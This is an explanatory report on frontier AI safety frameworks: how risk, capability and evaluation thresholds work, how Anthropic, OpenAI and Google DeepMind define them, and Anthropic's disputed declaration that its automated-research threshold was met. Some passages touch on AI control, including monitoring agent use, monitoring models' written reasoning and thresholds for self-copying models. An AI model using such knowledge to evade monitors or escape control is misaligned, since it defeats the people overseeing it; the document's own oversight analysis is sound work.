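# Common standards for frontier AI safety frameworks, and who should set their thresholds

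## What a frontier AI safety framework is and how its thresholds work

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the best existing models. They can write, program, reason and carry out many other kinds of task. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but neither would count today.

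A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that develops tests for dangerous abilities in AI. The frameworks most often cover the risks of AI helping with biological weapons, AI helping with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

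In a framework, a company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will not release the model, or will not train a stronger one, until it has certain safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as limits on access, monitoring of users, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). All twelve companies in METR's survey describe safeguards for released models. Nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for stopping a model's development.

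### Why companies began to write them in 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of these frameworks in early 2023 and helped Anthropic write the first one, which Anthropic published on 19 September. The British government then asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting at the start of November. OpenAI published its own framework in December.

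Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning at that summit. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) argued that AI's general improvement is predictable, but when a model will acquire a particular skill is not, and some skills are dangerous. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly have a rocket boost. Although a company in that position cannot predict what its next model will be able to do, it can state in advance how it will respond.

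The conditional form also had political appeal. METR pitched it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it far too early to worry. Development halts if the dangerous abilities appear, and the policy imposes little burden if they never do. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests are accurate. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), reported that frameworks lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers can see that this work might one day delay the next model.

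Few of the people involved saw the frameworks as a final arrangement. Amodei called Anthropic's policy a "prototype" for regulation, and METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Several US states, including California, New York and Illinois, have since passed laws that deal with safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

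The following example shows how the parts of a framework fit together. An imaginary company has just trained a new model. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The company worries that a small group without special training could use the model to make a biological weapon and kill a thousand people or more. It writes down how this could happen: who would try, what they lack today, and what the model could supply. This account is called a risk model, or threat model.

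A **risk threshold** sets how much risk is too much, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. The company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. Other industries use similar limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

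**The capability threshold.** A limit on risk does not yet tell engineers what to look for in a model. For that the company needs a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards become compulsory. A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, connects the two. For each route to harm,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

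where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by a success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that ten groups a year try, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance with books and search engines alone. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 100,000. If the model raises each group's chance to p, it adds 10 × (p − 0.000001), and this sum reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000 when p is 0.000011. So the company can tolerate a model that makes novices up to eleven times as likely to succeed. The extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model, compared with the tools they already had, goes by the name of uplift. Real frameworks mostly describe it in words, for instance as "significant" help to people with a basic technical education.

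The **evaluation threshold** is the test result that the company takes as evidence that the model has reached the capability threshold. The company can't measure that elevenfold rise directly, because doing so would mean letting people try. Instead, it has volunteers with some scientific training attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. Its experts judge that if the model's users succeed twice as often, the real uplift could be close to elevenfold, so the company sets the evaluation threshold at twice the success rate. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offers a good standard for this step. It says a threshold should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met it. It also suggests setting the threshold deliberately low,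 so that a model triggers it before becoming dangerous.

In the test, 12 per cent of the volunteers with only the internet complete the exercise, compared with 30 per cent of those with the model, a rate two and a half times as high. If the testers had prompted the model badly, or used a version trained to refuse such questions, they might have wrongly concluded that the model made no difference. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

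The result is above the threshold, so the company is not allowed to release the model as it stands. It can still choose among release conditions, which are the ways of making a model available: internal use only, vetted customers, public access or downloadable weights. It can also add safeguards or stop.

METR's original essay used this case and named two requirements for safeguards. Refusals, monitoring or restrictions on use must prevent users from getting the dangerous help, and thieves must be unable to take the weights and strip out the refusals. The company then checks the safeguards against its risk threshold. Its experts guess that the unprotected model would give each group a chance of 50 in a million, which would add about 1 in 2,000 to the yearly risk, five times the limit. If the safeguards stop nine groups out of ten, the added risk falls to about 1 in 20,000 per year, which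 is below the limit, so the company can release the model.

The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If a hundred groups try each year instead of ten, the risk from the same model with the same safeguards is still five times the limit. Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies had mostly skipped the risk threshold. Companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but neglected how likely that harm was.

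*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that capability thresholds were still the most common type a year later. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and they indicate risk more directly than the amount of computation used in training. That amount is simple to count, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so the Forum would use it only as a first filter.

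### Questions of fact and questions of value

Most steps in the chain involve two questions: what the model can do, and how much risk is acceptable. The first is a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer, while the second is a question of values that no experiment can answer.

| Step | What someone has to find out | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | How a model could contribute to mass harm | Which harms the framework covers |
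| Risk threshold | What risks people already live with | How much added risk is acceptable |
| Capability threshold | How far an ability raises the chance of harm | How much margin to leave for error |
| Evaluation threshold | How well a test result tracks the real ability | Whether to risk false alarms or missed warnings |
| Test | What the model can do | How much time and money to spend on looking |
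| Decision | Whether the result is over the line | What to do when the evidence is unclear |
| Safeguards | How well they hold against a determined attacker | How much cost and inconvenience to accept |

Values matter most in setting the risk threshold. The imaginary company did not derive its 1 in 10,000 from biology or computer science. The number expresses a risk tolerance, the level of risk a decision-maker is willing to accept for the expected benefits. A model that could teach a terrorist could also help someone working on a vaccine. Koessler and colleagues break the choice down into how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty in all of these. A virologist can help judge how closely the volunteers' exercise resembles the real thing, but she has no more authority to choose the 1 in 10,000 than anyone else who would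 be exposed to the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In an account titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned that a precise probability can conceal the value judgement behind it.

The row on decisions describes something that has already happened. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The companies treated this doubt as a reason for caution, but a company with a higher risk tolerance could have looked at the same results and released its model without the extra safeguards.

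### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

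Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in early 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would also explain how it chose those thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below its thresholds.

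That is a strong promise about what happens at a threshold, but each company decides where to set its own. Companies also choose their own tests and whether to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. They are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they alone decide what is appropriate. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the commitments are voluntary, name no assessor and set no penalty. A company could comply fully with a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years.

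The next day, governments took on the harder task of developing shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit. When that summit took place, the organisers of the Paris workshop still listed as open questions how to measure against each type of threshold, how to build agreement on thresholds, and what should happen when a model crosses one.

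### What a common standard could mean

People who call for standard frameworks may mean different things. The most modest proposal is a common document structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, reducing risk, and internal governance. The Seoul commitments also mostly set out a common structure. A shared outline lets outsiders compare policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this for twelve companies on 65 criteria. But two companies can fill in the same outline with very different numbers.

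Common tests go further. If the imaginary company and a rival both ran the volunteer exercise under the same conditions, anyone could compare their results. The companies have some interest in this, and according to Painter they often ask METR which tests could represent each threshold. Even with a common test, the rival might not act until its model's users succeeded five times as often, whereas the first company acts when they succeed twice as often.

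Common limits would take that choice away from both. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), aims to do this by having federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities.

A common limit achieves little without a common test, because a company could stay under the limit by using an easier test. When the first framework came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told VentureBeat that, with the same company releasing and testing models, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy" (*Anthropic’s new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*). Anterola and colleagues accordingly define harmonisation as a common floor, meaning a minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it that apply to every company, with each company free to be stricter.

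## How the companies' thresholds differ, and who decides that one has been reached

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but they describe the danger point differently. The table below paraphrases their capability thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which the company still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) called that document the foundation of its approach to severe risks in May 2026, and applied the thresholds again in August. For Google DeepMind, the table follows version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version that Anterola and colleagues compared with the others in July 2026.

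| Company and version | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | *Known weapons:* the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. *New weapons:* it can stand in for the few specialists able to design one. | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. |
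| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | *High:* the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. *Critical:* it can do this against many of the best-defended systems without human help. | *High:* the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *Critical:* it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the laboratory engineering itself. | *High:* the model is worth as much as a skilled engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. *Critical:* it outperforms human researchers, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. |
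| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". | AI has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. |

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a provisional entry for them, which described serious risks but left the threshold to be set later. Anthropic deleted the entry when it rewrote the policy that month. It still tests its models' hacking abilities, but it has not promised any particular response if they turn out to be dangerous.

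The companies word their biological weapons thresholds similarly but measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Any help those 2023 models could give therefore counts towards the threshold at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not towards Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. OpenAI also describes the attacker by technical education, as does Anthropic in its lower threshold, while Google DeepMind refers to the attacker's resources. A rich beginner therefore fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions better than Google DeepMind's.

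For automated AI research, all three companies refer to the speed of progress, and Anterola and colleagues concluded that a single limit on that speed could already cover all three wordings. However, a company that doubled its pace of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but not the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, and Google DeepMind gives no number.

### One set of test results at three companies

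In a hypothetical case, all three companies have built the same new model and obtained the same results from testing it against a simulated corporate network with ordinary defences. In six of ten attempts, the model broke in, spread through the network and stole the data without human help.

OpenAI would probably classify the model as High, because it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The company would then have to put safeguards in place before releasing it. The definition doesn't depend on how many criminals would use the model.

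After the test, Google DeepMind must estimate how much harm the model would add, which depends on the attackers as well as the model. Suppose that criminals make 2,000 attempts a year on companies of this kind, that 1 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10 million. The yearly damage is then $200 million. If the model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the damage rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. If Google DeepMind's analysts take "severe scale" to mean an extra $1 billion a year, the model is below the threshold and the framework requires no new safeguards.

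A colleague might object that cheap automated attacks would also attract more attackers. If the number of attempts tripled to 6,000, 180 would succeed and cause $1.8 billion of damage. The model would have added $1.6 billion of that, which would put it over the threshold without any new test results.

Anthropic could find the same results alarming and add safeguards. But its policy has no cyber threshold, so outsiders could not accuse the company of breaking a commitment if it did nothing.

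A threshold based on abilities is easier to check, but it may impose safeguards on a model that few criminals would use. A threshold based on added harm is closer to what people care about, but honest analysts can reach opposite answers if they make different guesses about what criminals would do. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless judged that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, which makes a common minimum standard feasible at that level. They found no equivalent at the other two companies for OpenAI's Critical level.

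### What the other frameworks have in common

Companies across the industry agree most on procedure. In its December 2025 survey of twelve frameworks, METR found that all twelve include a process for updating the policy and some form of accountability, such as internal oversight. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, and nine set out when or how often the company will test its models. Only nine contain capability thresholds, and the three without them are Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's.

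METR counted whether each framework contained an element, but frameworks that share an element can differ widely in what they say about it. Among the nine companies with capability thresholds, G42's threshold concerns a model that helps someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, a condition that becomes harder to meet as other companies release similar models. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk. The companies also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. METR made its count before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the tally for Anthropic describes a version that no longer applies.

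A more demanding comparison, the assessment of twelve companies on 65 criteria, appeared the same month. It drew the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and weighted them. They covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Almost all of them failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, say which capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

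These grades are based on documents, so a company that takes careful precautions but publishes little about them will score badly, while one that ignores its own well-written policy will score well. The totals also depend on a judgement about how much weight to give each criterion. Even so, without the missing risk tolerances, an outsider can't tell whether two companies' capability thresholds correspond to the same level of danger.

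### Who declares that a model has reached a threshold

All three companies decide for themselves whether a threshold has been reached. At Anthropic, staff experts write a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

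OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gives an unusually detailed account of such a decision. Over a few days, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra had shown large advances in programming and hacking. The company combined the results with expert opinion and concluded, the night before publication, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever Astra was used as an agent. It also said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

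In this case the threshold worked much as intended. OpenAI had written it more than a year earlier, and treated doubt as a reason to act. But OpenAI also ran the tests, chose the experts and drew the conclusion. If it had decided that the evidence fell just short, the public might never have learned that the question had come up.

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in inviting outsiders to check its reasoning, but whether it must do so depends partly on its own judgment. The company must obtain an external review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and contains significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Outside review is therefore optional when Anthropic says a model is still below the threshold, which is when review might matter most, because an outsider might disagree.

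Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has also sought reviews that its rules did not require. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal its confidential information.

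The company also controls the wording of its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. In May 2026 the company changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant uplift, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The change may well be an improvement, since a bottleneck in expertise is more specific than "help". But Anthropic made the change for its own models, shortly before reporting on whether they had reached the threshold.

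Outside reviewers have also questioned whether the published evidence justifies the conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen additional private material. This criticism concerned the evidence and did not imply that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had itself written in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

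### How Anthropic came to declare its research threshold met

This threshold became the subject of a public dispute later in the year. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, and nobody in the dispute claimed that such a model existed. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It requires that

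- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI gave such help;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power;
- if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

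Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles the gain made in a year. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, two years' progress happens in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, an improvement that normally takes three years.

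The researchers who find those improvements must speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, making discoveries three times as fast with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guessed that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to sustain a doubling. She called this very uncertain, but noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

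Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July, clarifying that the threshold would not be met if AI were merely keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had on 15 July. The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts. It attributed the speed-up in 2025 mainly to causes other than AI, but called AI a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

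The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

METR read both versions and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

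The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Describing the estimate as "less than 2" was accurate, but it made a result very close to 2 sound like a clear negative.

On the same day in November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

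METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

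These numbers suggest that progress had sped up, but they aren't enough to determine whether it had doubled. METR had seen better evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one laboratory speeds up its research would help its rivals. But the redactions also prevent the public from checking the strongest part of the case.

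Outsiders also could not easily have reconstructed the trend from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public models alone were consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the unreleased models made it hard to deny that progress was accelerating.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the private evidence. She read the public report alongside Anthropic's definition and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold.

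On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

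The day before, in the safety documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR had tested the model in September and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's statement about this model is compatible with the statement from the following day, which concerned the company's expected rate of progress.

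It makes sense to include expectations in the definition, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed one only after it was over. But a forecast is even harder for an outsider to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

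Reaching the threshold also does not commit Anthropic to every safeguard it recommends. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a log of all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of trouble. It will publish risk reports on its progress and have outsiders review them. Its policy also describes stricter safeguards that it thinks every developer should have at this point, including protection against the strongest attackers and against the developer's own most senior staff. Anthropic treats those as recommendations for the industry and says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the prospectus, it said that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

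### Whether the field benefits from having many approaches

There is a reasonable case for letting companies set different thresholds, because nobody knows yet how best to measure these dangers and a standard fixed too early could lock in a mistake. Microsoft defends its descriptive thresholds this way, saying they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving".

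Anthropic's early experience supports the argument. Its first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later the company decided that the abilities it had described should prompt further testing rather than stronger safeguards. It had also promised to test its models every three months, but changed the interval to six because the shorter one left too little time to improve the tests. And it had promised to build a safety margin into its tests, but found that it could not predict the size of the margin with any confidence. If a regulator had copied the 2023 policy into law, every company would have had to follow rules that Anthropic itself soon found unhelpful.

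But learning from this variety requires comparing the results, which is hard because the companies use different tests, many of them private, and apply different thresholds to different models. If one company reports that its model has reached a threshold and another does not, an outsider can't easily tell whether the second company has a safer model or a higher threshold.

Companies have also been slow to adopt the useful ideas that the variety of frameworks has produced. According to the 65-criteria assessment, a company could score 52 per cent by adopting all the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. The highest actual score was 35 per cent.

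The argument for experimenting is also much stronger for tests than for limits. Trying several ways to measure whether a model helps a novice build a weapon may show which works best. Comparing different limits can't show how much added risk of mass death is acceptable, because that is a choice about values. A common minimum standard would still let companies try better tests and stricter limits, and would rule out only more permissive approaches, such as having no cyber threshold.

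## What researchers inside the labs have said about who should decide

Some of the people who build and test frontier models have asked for outsiders to have more say over how companies handle dangerous ones, mostly by checking the companies' work, writing rules for it, or helping the whole field slow down. Few have directly addressed who should choose the acceptable level of risk. An auditor, for example, could confirm the imaginary company's test results and still have no say over its limit of 1 in 10,000.

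### Regulation, once someone knows what to write

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training at the time, discussed company policies at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. The recording dates from 30 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its first policy. Joseph had not designed the policy, but he had to plan the training of new models around its tests.

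Joseph said that safety policies like Anthropic's were not "a substitute for regulation", because only regulation can constrain a company that has no policy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Anthropic's policy was full of words such as "unlikely" and "substantial", which left the company a lot of room for interpretation. Joseph accepted the criticism and said the policy relied on people inside the company applying it in good faith. He thought whistleblowers and public discussion could put some pressure on a company, but that "very strict requirements" would in the end have to come from regulation.

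He also thought it was too early to write them, because nobody knew in 2024 what the tests or the rules should be. He hoped that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each try their own approach and report the results, and that policymakers would then use those results to design regulations.

Wiblin pointed out that a large corporation can't approve its own accounts, and suggested that an outside group with different incentives should decide whether a model is too dangerous. Joseph replied that this would be "great" and that he would feel more comfortable with it, but called it "currently not practical". He said that accountancy is an established profession with clear rules, whereas there was no auditor whom everyone trusted to certify that a model could not, for example, copy itself across the internet.

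Even a good auditor would depend on the company's staff. Joseph's biggest worry about Anthropic's policy was that testers might miss abilities that someone more skilled might draw out of a model. He said outsiders could invent new tests and describe new dangers, but the work of drawing out a model's abilities had to happen inside the company.

Wiblin also asked whether Anthropic should put numbers on the risks it accepts, such as the yearly chance that someone steals a model's weights. Joseph thought staff should estimate such numbers and discuss them with close colleagues. He was warier of publishing them, because people would assume the company had calculated numbers that were really its security experts' judgement. He did not say who should choose the numbers.

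Wiblin made the most forceful demands in the interview. He concluded that company policies would eventually have to become law, with outside groups operating them, and he wanted "external shackles" on the companies. Joseph agreed that the policies should not replace regulation, but described them as a supplement and a way of learning what regulation should contain.

### Outside experts with access to the details

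Before any company had a framework, some lab researchers wanted outside testing. *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, May 2023) describes a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several non-profits. They proposed that companies test models during training and share the results with regulators, other labs and scientists. Outside experts would then test each model before its release and also report to a regulator. The lead author, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, told Kahn that outside evaluation would make developers more accountable and test their safety claims. He wanted outside evaluators "in addition to the internal staff". Kahn does not say who would set the pass mark.

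Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). In an interview that Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah spoke for himself and gave a much fuller account of what he wants from outsiders.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that third-party evaluators seemed like one of the best options. He said they could spend years learning how a company works and make detailed judgements without the biases of its employees. He doubted that the politics of the time would allow this. As a fallback, he suggested scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, for which Zach Stein-Perlman reads the companies' safety documents closely and grades them.

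He had a practical reason for preferring auditors to published test scores. A reader who learns that a model solved 10 of 12 hacking challenges can't tell what that implies, while an auditor could look at the challenges and how the company graded the answers. Shah said that Google DeepMind publishes its safety reports mainly to record that it has formally judged a model safe, and less to let outsiders "independently check our work".

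Wiblin asked Shah about a common complaint, that companies seem to raise the threshold for danger each time their models approach it. Shah answered that testers learn more about what to look for from every new model, so they improve their tests and their accounts of how harm could happen. But he admitted that from the outside this is "not that easily distinguishable" from raising the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic's rewording of its biological weapons threshold in May 2026 raised this difficulty, and an auditor who had followed the work could have said which explanation fitted better.

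Wiblin then described how central banks supervise commercial banks. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England employ expensive experts who examine the banks' books and talk to the banks constantly about emerging risks. Shah called this "almost exactly the kind of model that I would want". He also said that somebody needs to watch the AI companies and hold them accountable, and that governments are a natural choice.

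Shah's team at Google can recommend against releasing a model, but the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it. Shah didn't object to this. He thought a safety team should give decision-makers good information, and that it was unhealthy for the team to treat the rest of the company as an adversary.

### Disagreement over fixed rules

Joseph wanted Anthropic's policy to become more precise over time and hoped that regulators would learn from it. Shah was much more sceptical of writing rules in advance. He argued that a clever company will find a way around a rule unless the rule is so strict that it is hugely burdensome. He also had little faith in companies' binding promises and preferred to have outsiders judge what companies actually do.

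Shah also opposed requiring companies to finish testing for dangerous capabilities before each release, disagreeing with the 2023 paper led by his colleague Shevlane. Companies want to release new models as soon as they can, so the requirement gives them a reason to prefer quick tests over thorough ones. He thought the benefit was small because AI improves fairly smoothly. If last month's model was well below a threshold that the company had set with some margin, this month's model should be safe too.

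He made an exception for tests of what a model is inclined to do, rather than what it can do. Small changes late in training can alter a model's behaviour a lot, so a company that relies on the model behaving well has to check each new version before releasing it.

How well the main argument works depends on the speed of progress. If progress doubles in speed, a margin that used to cover two months of improvement covers only one, and is used up a month after the last test. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Shah expected that automated research could one day make progress much faster in calendar time. A company following his approach would then have to test more often or widen its margins, and outsiders would need some way to tell whether it had.

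Shah is open to at least one common limit. Today's models do much of their difficult reasoning in written text, which people and monitoring software can read. Wiblin asked whether a company could cap how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. Shah thought this was feasible and said it would be "even better for it to be a broader industry standard", since he generally prefers measures that don't rely on one company acting alone. His team was about to publish a method for calculating this amount from a model's design, which makes a fixed limit much easier to set here than for help with biological weapons.

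### What more than a thousand employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is by far the largest collective statement from inside the companies. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July and later reached 1,171 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

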